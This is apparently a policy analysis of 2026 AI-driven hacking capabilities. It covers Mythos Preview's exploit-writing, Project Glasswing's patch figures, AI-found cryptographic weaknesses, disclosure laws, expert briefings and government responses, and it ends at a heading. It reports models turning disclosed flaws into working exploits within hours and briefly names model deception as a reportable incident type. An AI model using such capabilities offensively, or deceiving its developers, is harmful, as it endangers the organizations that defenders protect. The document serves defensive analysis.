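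Anthropic gave the model only to selected technology and security companies, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The companies presumably heard about the model before the public did, since the program began on the day of the announcement. Like the Conficker group, the program worked through a choke point, because a few dozen companies write much of the software that everyone else runs. A small clinic, for example, had no access and had to rely on the news and general advice, such as the briefing that a group of experts wrote over a weekend in April.

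Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 June, counted 1,596 flaws reported to the software's maintainers, of which 97 had been fixed.

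The 6% figure covers only the 1,596 reports, many of which were probably only weeks old. The PHP security team's experience also shows how long a few volunteers can take to check a report. The figure does not describe the whole program, because the separate count of 10,000 flaws includes those that partners found, some of them probably in their own products.

Anthropic later claimed 421 fixes in its public ledger of findings. That is 26% of the flaws reported by June, and the true share was probably lower because any later reports would reduce it. The security firm VulnCheck checked the ledger after five months and could not reconcile its entries. The main list had 82 public catalog numbers and 77 identifiers from GitHub, a code-sharing site, but the separate lists of each had only 70 and 49. Even the larger figures total only 159. Some fixes never get a number, so the claim of 421 could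 still be true, but outsiders cannot confirm it. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates do not show when each finding became public.

Schneier complained in his post that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. VulnCheck's doubts about the ledger support his complaint about the figures. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repaired software to users.

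The backlog matters more because attackers can now study patches faster. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported a test in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. The testers chose flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, so that it could not repeat a published attack. At the 30-day pace in the theory section, owners would have fixed 38% of their systems after three weeks but 2% after one day.

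### The cryptographic weaknesses

Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and check each other's digital signatures. The two common kinds, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that nobody has publicly shown how to solve fast enough to break them. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST, the US standards agency, published replacements in 2024, known as post-quantum standards.

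AI companies disclosed three sets of results about cryptography in the second half of 2026 and said the least about the one with the most practical importance. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack that weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and another that worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

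The second set of results concerned lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic gave its results privately to several cryptographers on 16 November, and they published an assessment on 30 November, the day the results came out. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) names the standards concerned and estimates that attacking even their smallest versions would take a large quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations, which is out of reach. The group advised continuing the move to the new standards, choosing their strongest versions, and designing systems so that a single algorithm can be replaced quickly.

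The third set affected cryptography already in use. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some systems in use. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the faster move, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto).

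The two messages could easily confuse readers, since one was a call for immediate action and the other a denial of an immediate threat. They are consistent if the attack is expensive today and likely to get cheaper. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

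Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new, valid and unrelated to the lattice results. Whitehouse said it concerned algorithms in use but posed no immediate threat, and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation is less independent than a second discovery would be. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organizations should move their most important systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse said the dates "aren't optional".

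In their joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

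Both companies had planned to move to those standards several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. The new schedule is probably better evidence of how seriously they take the weaknesses than anything they wrote, because the change is expensive and disruptive.

| Link | Mythos Preview | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | About a month of tests before 7 April | "In recent months", exact dates withheld |
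| Notice to government | No date given | "Promptly", date withheld |
| Notice to selected defenders | By 7 April, to Glasswing partners | By 2 December, to Cloudflare and perhaps others |
| Publication | 7 April, by Anthropic | 2 December by US agencies, 5 December by the companies |
| Withheld | The model, and details of unrepaired flaws | The algorithms and the methods |

Outsiders cannot calculate how long the warning took without the date of discovery. Telling a government first is also risky, because it may want to use the weakness to read other countries' messages. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the official US process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw leans towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on mathematics. The agencies did warn the public in this case, but the companies' account does not show whether the companies would have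 published if the agencies had objected.

### What a defender can do without the algorithm's name

Within hours of the NSA's appeal, people were trying to infer what it had left out. The NSA had told operators to look for several methods, including most elliptic curves, but not the larger curves P-384 and P-521. It had also accepted RSA with long keys as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the popular 256-bit curves, which protect much of the web, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Soghoian reports that a source later told Schneier the same about P-256, one of those curves.

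Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's 2025 guidance had already preferred the same larger curves and long RSA keys, so the list might have looked much the same without any new attack. This weakens the argument from the list, but Valsorda also argued from the NSA's decision to allow hybrids, which it had previously advised against. Hybrids combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker must break both. The change suggests haste, but not which algorithm caused it. On public evidence, the 256-bit curves are only a best guess.

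The secrecy may therefore have achieved less than the companies and agencies hoped. If Valsorda is right, skilled attackers can use the same clues to decide where to direct their own AI models, while most administrators still don't know what is wrong. But the method is much harder to reconstruct than the name, so withholding it probably delays attackers.

Unusually, this warning came with a remedy but no named flaw. The post-quantum standards already existed, so defenders could act without settling the argument. Hurst and Valsorda agreed that the priority is to adopt hybrid key exchange for traffic that must stay secret for years, because someone may be recording it now to decrypt later, and a later upgrade will not protect copies already made.

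A rule usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca shows who needs to hurry. Let s be the number of years for which information must stay secret, m the years needed to move to new cryptography, and z the years until an attack becomes practical. Some recorded traffic will become readable while it still matters if

s + m > z

Suppose the move takes four years and attacks become practical in ten. A hospital whose records must stay secret for 20 years is already exposed, since 20 + 4 is more than 10. A shop whose orders are sensitive for two years is safe. If the new discoveries cut z from ten years to five, the shop is exposed too, unless it finishes the move in three years. The shop can work this out without knowing the algorithm, but it needs an estimate of z, which neither the agencies nor the companies gave.

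Signatures follow a different rule, because a forged signature works only while somebody still accepts the old method. The move must be complete before attacks become practical, so m must be less than z. An attacker who could forge a signature might impersonate a website or issue a false software update. Valsorda advises using post-quantum signatures where possible, and long RSA keys or the P-384 curve where equipment cannot yet handle them.

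The NSA's urgency need not apply to everyone. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas hardly anyone will care about an old shopping history. Many people will also be protected without doing anything. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption and that devices with automatic updates will get the rest of the improvement.

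Organizations with specialized equipment have more to do. They can list the algorithms each system uses, as the NSA recommended, and ask suppliers whether an update can change them. Hurst suggests asking before buying, and avoiding devices that would need a new circuit board to change algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise treats the ability to swap algorithms as the test of readiness. That ability would help whichever algorithm fails next.

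It will still take years. After the 2008 DNS emergency, the White House told federal agencies to add signatures to their domain names by December 2009 so that resolvers could recognize forged answers. Hurst notes that NIST can still find federal domains without them. Soghoian fears the opposite mistake, that vague warnings will lead to hurried upgrades that take important systems down. His account of the first two days supports this concern. Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the advisories, and NIST posted a short statement that named no algorithms. According to Soghoian, the experts who knew the details had agreed to keep them secret.

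### What obliges a laboratory to speak, and what discourages it

The main legal reporting duties cover incidents much better than capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Such incidents include injuries caused by loss of control over a model and certain dangerous cases of a model deceiving its developer. Neither a laboratory test in which a model writes 181 exploits nor a mathematical discovery would normally count.

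Another provision of the same law comes closer to covering capability jumps. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those summaries are confidential, so officials could learn of a risk without any defender being warned. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, but that duty also begins only after an incident.

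The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, meaning actual harm such as a death or the disruption of essential services. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice also agree to send regulators a safety report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. That report could describe a jump, but it would come late if the company had been testing the model privately for months. In the United States, the framework for giving the government access to models before release is voluntary.

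Industry agreements cover capabilities more directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is voluntary and covers the companies that build the models, so a power company would hear nothing through it unless a member or the Forum chose to pass the information on. Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their December statement but did not mention the Forum in it.

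Rivals also have a reason to keep quiet, since competitors learn that something is possible when a laboratory announces that its model can do it. In September, Axios described both Anthropic and OpenAI as trying to reassure governments about risk while preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning might frighten investors or advertise the product's capabilities. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Laboratories therefore probably have the most incentive to disclose abilities that are impressive and already under control, and the least incentive to disclose those that would delay a release.

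Researchers inside the laboratories may see a capability jump before their managers decide what to say about it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

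The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

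The two accounts could both be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about what staff send to outside evaluators, and enforcing it can still make other staff afraid to contact them. The public record does not show what the researchers shared or whether OpenAI had approved it, so it is unclear whether the dismissals were fair. California's law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, but it does not cover reports to an evaluator such as METR. A researcher who notices a jump and thinks the company is moving too slowly therefore has clearer legal protection for telling a prosecutor than for telling an outside evaluator, who is better able to check the finding.

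## Expert and industry briefings on AI hacking, April to August 2026

Within a week of the Mythos Preview announcement on 7 April, a group of security specialists wrote *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a free plan for organizations without access to the model. Its publishers were the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that works on cloud computing security; the training institute SANS; the AI security conference [un]prompted; and the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a community that writes security guidance.

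Reports give three dates for the paper's release. The Cloud Security Alliance dates it to Sunday, 12 April. SANS Institute (2026) announced it as released "today" on 14 April. The patching company Automox wrote that it came out on Saturday, which was 11 April, but also that it came out five days after Anthropic's announcement, which points to 12 April. Most likely, the paper went online on 12 April and the publishers formally announced it two days later.

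Gadi Evron, chief executive of the security firm Knostic, led the writing with Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance and Rob Lee of SANS. According to SANS, more than 60 named contributors worked on the draft and more than 250 security chiefs reviewed it, all in a single weekend. The contributors included Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, and Joshua Saxe, who had founded the COVID-19 coalition in 2020. Everyone took part as an individual, so their participation did not commit their employers to anything.

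### Thirteen risks and eleven actions

The briefing includes a register of 13 risks, of which an unsigned online summary describes five as critical, seven as high and one as medium. The critical risks are that attackers will exploit flaws faster, that defenders will automate too little of their work, that nobody will be managing the AI agents a company already uses, that staff will detect and respond to attacks too slowly, and that the company's method of estimating risk is out of date. The briefing matches each risk to four published security frameworks, which helps a large company fit the register into its existing paperwork.

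The 11 priority actions have start times ranging from this week to the next six months. The first is to point AI agents at the organization's own code this week, before attackers do the same. The last is to build, within 12 months, a permanent "vulnerability operations" team that constantly searches all the organization's software for unknown flaws and automates the repairs. SecurityWeek's *'Mythos-Ready' Security* (2026) observed that none of the basic measures among the other actions was new, but that many firms had never carried them out properly.

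The clinic from the theory section, whose computers an outside contractor runs, shows how much of this a small organization could do.

| Measure in the briefing | Could the clinic do it? |
|---|---|
| Have AI agents search its own code | It has none, but it can ask its software suppliers whether they do this |
| Require logins that resist phishing | Yes, often with services it already pays for |
| Divide the network and filter outgoing traffic | Yes, as a one-time job for the contractor |
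| Rehearse several serious incidents in one week | Yes, on paper, if the contractor takes part |
| Ask for more security staff | Hardly, since it has none |
| Build a vulnerability operations team | No |
| Work with an ISAC or CERT | Yes, if one serves it |

The clinic could carry out most of the older measures but almost none of the new ones. The paper acknowledged that size and budget would make parts of the timetable unrealistic, and encouraged organizations with little money to rely on ISACs, CERTs and similar bodies. This was reasonable advice, but seven months earlier the Multi-State ISAC had begun charging the small governments that most needed its help.

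Some of the advice also conflicts. The authors wanted organizations to patch faster but to wait before installing some updates, in case an attacker had tampered with them. They acknowledged this and called for a nuanced policy, which a contractor with 40 clients may not have time to write. SecurityWeek was surprised to find nothing about backups. That is a serious gap for the clinic, because a tested backup is one of the cheapest protections against an attacker who destroys or locks its records.

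The authors compared the task to the Y2K problem, when programmers had to repair software that could not handle dates after 1999. The industry met that deadline through coordinated work. Unlike a capability warning, however, Y2K had a known date and a specific fault.

### The Zero Day Clock

The briefing's main statistic came from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp, security chief at the firm Sysdig. According to SANS, it showed that the mean time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than one day in 2026.

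According to Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the calculation covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, about 1.5% of those published. For each one, the site subtracts the date the US national flaw database published it from the date of the first recorded exploitation. The site then groups the flaws by the year in their catalog numbers, drops the top and bottom 5% of each group, and averages the rest.

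| Year of flaw | Flaws | Median delay, days | Trimmed mean, days | Exploited by the day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 613 | 22% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026, by May | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% |

SANS gave the wrong year for the 2.3-year figure. The table lists a mean of 830 days, or 2.3 years, for 2018, and the summary of the briefing also gives 2018. Tom's Hardware used the same series as SANS but started from 2021, and described a fall from nearly a year to just over a day.

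The end point is less stable. The mean for 2026 was 1.6 days in early March, 9 hours in the briefing and 2.4 days in May, and by August it had fallen below zero, according to the security company StackHawk. The group has only 44 flaws, so a handful of new entries can move the mean by days. The definition also changed. In February, Zero Day Clock measured the time to the first working exploit, including demonstration code that researchers had posted on GitHub, while the later method counts only flaws with confirmed attacks.

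The delays for the early years are probably much too long. CISA's list began in November 2021, so a flaw published in mid-2018 and attacked a week later could appear to have a delay of more than three years, unless another source recorded the attack earlier. The site uses the dates of published exploit code to fill part of this gap. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, argued that the chart mostly reflects the poor quality of the older data. Jericho works on a rival commercial database, which counted 89 flaws attacked before disclosure in 2024, compared with the Clock's 320, and so has an interest in finding fault. But the objection about dates does not depend on which database is better.

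The delays for 2026 are too short for a different reason. When the site last audited its figures, on 11 May, flaws published in 2026 had been public for at most about 130 days, so longer delays could not yet appear in the data. Half of the 2018 flaws took 771 days or more to be exploited, so the same cutoff would have removed at least half of them and raised the share exploited by the day of publication from 19% to at least 38%. Some of the apparent collapse in 2026 therefore comes from the method. The audit would not have caught this, because it checked whether the site had applied its own rules correctly.

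The mean also hides how much the delays vary. Even in 2018, when the mean was 2.3 years, owners had no time to patch about one exploited flaw in five. In 2026 they still had some time for about one in three. The site also includes negative delays, so a flaw attacked 90 days before publication and another attacked 90 days after it average out to zero, although neither was attacked within hours of publication. Faster patching would not have helped with the first flaw. The statistic therefore supports the briefing's advice to divide networks and restrict logins, which limit the damage from unknown flaws, more than it supports faster patching.

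The direction of the trend is still right. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects figures from the security firm Mandiant, which put the delay at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. That is a fall of about 70 days rather than more than two years. Most of it came before 2024, as did nearly all of the fall in the Clock's median, so Mythos Preview cannot have caused it. Defenders had already lost their head start on many flaws, and the new models could eliminate it for the rest.

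### Speed over polish, and who sells the remedy

Evron told SANS that the group worked for three days because security chiefs "needed it now, not when it was perfect". The hurry made some sense, because boards were asking about Mythos Preview that week and a security chief with a ready-made presentation could use their attention before it faded. The group also expected other companies' models to match Mythos Preview within months, and models that anyone can download to do so within six months to a year. By October, OpenAI and developers of downloadable models had announced advances of their own, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026).

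The argument is weaker for the long-term actions. A week's delay in the advice would hardly affect a team that takes a year to build, and a week would have been enough to ask how the Zero Day Clock treats recent flaws. Since the paper could be updated, and was until 1 May, it might have been better to publish the board presentation first and the statistics and risk register later.

Several of the people who issued the warning also had something to sell. Knostic, Evron's company, promotes the briefing on a page that also advertises a product for finding and protecting AI coding agents. The briefing lists unmanaged agents among its five critical risks and recommends a free tool made by Knostic. SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance sell training. Automox, which sells patching software, was soon explaining to customers what "Mythos-ready" meant for their patching. Evron, Schneier and Heather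 Adkins of Google all contributed to the briefing and are also listed as backers in Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, so the statistic and the warning were not independent.

None of this makes the advice wrong, and the group's members gain little when a clinic improves its login security. The recommendation to introduce AI agents throughout the security team deserves more scrutiny. SecurityWeek noted that the agents would reduce the workload but also add new weaknesses for attackers to find. In a later survey of 1,300 security leaders, only 22% rated their AI defense tools as very effective.

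### Signs that anyone acted

That survey came from Chainguard, the software distributor that shipped the PHP patch early. According to *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026), 93% of the leaders surveyed were concerned that their organizations could not deal with AI-driven exploits quickly enough. But 66% of those at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion admitted knowingly leaving serious flaws open at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies below $250 million. Large companies blamed disruption to their operations (48%) and competing revenue priorities (46%), while small ones had trouble testing patches (59%). Another warning would not remove any of these obstacles. The gap between large and small companies may be partly an illusion, since large companies are more likely to have inventories that let them see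 which flaws they have left open.

Security budgets were rising before the briefing. The consultancy BCG surveyed 302 security chiefs in March 2026 and reported that more than 80% were still increasing their budgets into 2027. In October the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a survey of 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) reports that 87% of them expected spending to rise and nearly half expected to hire. The second survey's margin of error is about seven points, so the two surveys cannot show that the spring's warnings changed the share of companies raising budgets.

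Their buying plans did change. The chiefs in the October survey recalled that finding and managing weaknesses had been among their top priorities for 2026, but all seven of the most popular projects for 2027 involved AI. That shift matches the briefing, but it also matches what security vendors were advertising, and plans for next year don't show that practice had changed.

Consultants describe more change. Alspach quotes Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture, who estimated that about 80% of his clients' attention had first gone to faster patching and about 80% now went to rethinking their whole approach. Many were turning to continuous checks that rank weaknesses by how an attacker could use them, which is close to what the briefing recommended. Gary Brickhouse of GuidePoint Security said Mythos had sped up a change already under way. Both men sell these services, and both credited the model, not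 the paper. Alspach's sources agreed that progress varied greatly between organizations.

Patching speed would be the best test, but the figures published since April cannot be compared with earlier ones.

- The credit rating company Moody's put the median time to patch an exploited flaw at 87 days, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. That falls between the very different medians from Verizon and BitSight given earlier, so the method evidently matters more than the year.
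- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems, according to Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*.
- At 1,293 firms that the security company Detectify examined, between 86% and 97% of open serious flaws were at least 90 days old, according to Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*.

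The Detectify figure sounds the worst but is the least useful measure of how quickly companies fix flaws. Suppose a company learns of 100 serious flaws a month, fixes 95 immediately and never fixes the other five. After two years it has 120 open flaws, and 105 of them, or 88%, are more than 90 days old.

Publication dates can mislead too. In June the Cloud Security Alliance published survey results on organizations that miss a 24-hour patching window, but it ran the survey in January, before Mythos Preview existed. Verizon's next annual study will offer the fairest comparison if it uses the same method for 2026. To show an effect there, the briefing would have to reverse the slowdown of 2025, which Abbasi reports followed two years of improvement.

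No ISAC appears to have adopted the 11 actions as a standard for its members. The clearest change in rules that spring was CISA's June directive. Even if the next figures improve, separating the briefing's effect from that of the news about Mythos Preview will be nearly impossible.

### The open letter of 27 August

Four months later, on 27 August, AI companies joined the warning when OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 supporting organizations. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), the supporters included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, the banks Citigroup and Capital One, and the Center for Internet Security. The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would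 become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months and named hospitals and water plants among the likely targets.

They asked every organization to put cyber defense ahead of everything except critical business operations, fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and put other safeguards around systems it could not patch. Security and technology companies were to test their products against the latest AI models, share what they learned, and help operators of essential services install the tools. Governments were to pay for defense where staff or money was short, strengthen existing channels for sharing threat information, and impose consequences on attackers. AI developers were to provide access to their models, "significant funding", training and practical help.

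Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) noted that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and named no specific investments. The April briefing had at least given each action a start date. The letter proposed ways to measure progress, such as how many organizations are protected and how quickly attacks are contained, but nobody agreed to track these measures, and they had no baselines or targets.

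The prediction has the same weakness, because "far more widespread" has no threshold and nobody will be able to say in a year whether the letter was a false alarm. Mike Johnson, security chief at the carmaker Rivian, made a bolder prediction in April, telling SecurityWeek that any attacker would have abilities like those of Mythos by the end of the year.

John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SiliconANGLE that he accepted the letter's technical premise but did not share its signatories' optimism that AI gives defenders a chance to clear weaknesses that have piled up for years. He said repair in factories and utilities is "glacial" because operators must negotiate time to shut equipment down, and a machine that fails to restart can cost a fortune. If so, finding more flaws in a water plant mainly adds to the list of flaws that nobody has time to fix.

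Gallagher also compared an AI developer that keeps releasing stronger models while warning of disaster to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Most of the security vendors that signed already sold AI products, and OpenAI had its own security program, Daybreak. The comparison is unfair to the banks, which would be buying the security products, but fairer to the developers, who called for funding and model access that they could have announced in the same letter.

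The developers were also the signatories best placed to act without persuading anyone else. OpenAI, for example, can give a hospital access to a frontier model. In September OpenAI and the Center for Internet Security began the pilot described earlier, which is the sort of help the letter called for, though they may have been preparing it before anyone signed.

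## Government warnings about frontier AI in 2026

President Trump signed the American government's main response to Mythos Preview on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic announced the model. The volunteers who wrote the April briefing took five days. In the meantime, officials talked to industry in private. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reports that the National Cyber Director's office led early calls with technology and security companies about the implications of such models, but does not date them. The calls could only help the companies that took part.

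Trump had planned to sign the order in May but postponed the signing. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final text as nearly identical to the draft.

| Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | 5 | Experts publish their briefing |
| 22 May | 45 | Politico publishes the draft order |
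| 2 June | 56 | Trump signs the order |
| 10 June | 64 | CISA shortens federal agencies' repair deadlines |
| 12 June | 66 | Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models |
| 22 June | 76 | Five Eyes agencies issue a joint statement |
| 1 July | 85 | Anthropic restores the models |
| 14 July | 98 | White House launches the Gold Eagle clearinghouse |
| 4 October | 180 | Trump announces the "Super Intelligence Force" |

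### A clearinghouse and an early look at new models

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse would receive reports of software flaws, check and rank them, and pass them to those who could act on them. It would also coordinate the search for flaws so that companies did not duplicate scans of some programs and miss others. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, would take part voluntarily.

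The clearinghouse handles warnings about flaws, and the order created a separate arrangement for capabilities, due within 60 days. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, some of whom the developer and the government choose together.

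Under this arrangement, officials could have seen Mythos Preview from 8 March, close to the start of Anthropic's month of internal testing. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the draft had allowed 90 days, which would have started the window on 7 January. Officials would have lost little from the shorter window in that case, but it would matter for a model that its developer tested for longer.

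Early access helps officials detect and verify a capability jump, but the order gives little guidance on whom they should then tell. It lets agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to warn a hospital or a power company. Its closest provision instructs CISA to help small operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain security tools, which can include covered models "where appropriate".

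### The export controls of June

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the notice was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license, and calls the step unprecedented. An online service cannot easily verify each user's citizenship. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said the scope left it no choice but to switch off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone.

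Commerce later allowed specific trusted partners to have the models, and it withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The models returned the next day, after a 19-day absence. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means a product reaching people who should not have it. The word "now" suggests that the models or their safeguards had changed.

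The overnight removal of two products showed that officials were worried, but not what they were worried about. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government had not disclosed its order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". A company's security chief could not tell whether to prepare for a new kind of attack or dismiss the order as part of a political quarrel. A quarrel was plausible because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Anyone who had been using the models to find and repair flaws also lost access to them.

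### The case for a voluntary system, and the secrecy around it

The order disclaims any power to require a license for new AI models. Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and promises cooperation with industry to get the best technology to defenders quickly. Trump has also argued that restrictions could give China an advantage, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). The administration had a legal reason too, because it could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, as Just Security points out. Officials can also adjust an informal, voluntary process faster than a regulation, and a willing developer can explain its model to them.

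Critics think the word "voluntary" is misleading. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration agreed to a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, calls the program a de facto preapproval regime. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes company-by-company interventions without clear rules.

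The critics are right that a government's request carries more weight when that government has just forced a competitor's models offline. Developers now have a reason to tell officials less about dangerous new abilities, because they might lose the product for weeks. But Anthropic and OpenAI did tell the government about the cryptographic weaknesses that came to light in December, so this fear has not stopped disclosure altogether.

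According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework for early access in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished, so it was unclear which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so both pieces give one critic's view.

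Officials can reasonably argue for keeping the tests secret, because a published test would show attackers which abilities to look for and let developers train their models to produce the results they wanted. That argument does not justify keeping the procedure secret. Defenders could use a short statement saying that officials had examined a particular model and whether its abilities called for new precautions. Without one, official silence about a new model could mean that officials found nothing, that they found something they are keeping secret, or that the developer never submitted the model.

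### The Five Eyes statement

The broadest official warning came on 22 June from the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). They said that frontier AI would fundamentally change both attack and defense within months, according to *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026). They used the phrase "months, not years" to describe how quickly an organization's assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date, not to predict when a particular attack would happen. They also described AI as "already here".

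The agencies recommended removing unnecessary connections and access, patching faster, dealing with old unsupported systems, strengthening logins and permissions, and rehearsing for a break-in. The clinic in the previous section could start on all five with its contractor, but it could do almost none of the newer measures in the April briefing. The five steps, as Muncaster reports them, have no deadlines or targets, so a company that went from patching every 30 days to every 29 would technically have followed the advice. None of the steps is specific to AI, so a security team that had already ignored them had little new reason to act, except that five governments were now addressing its company's leaders directly.

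### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

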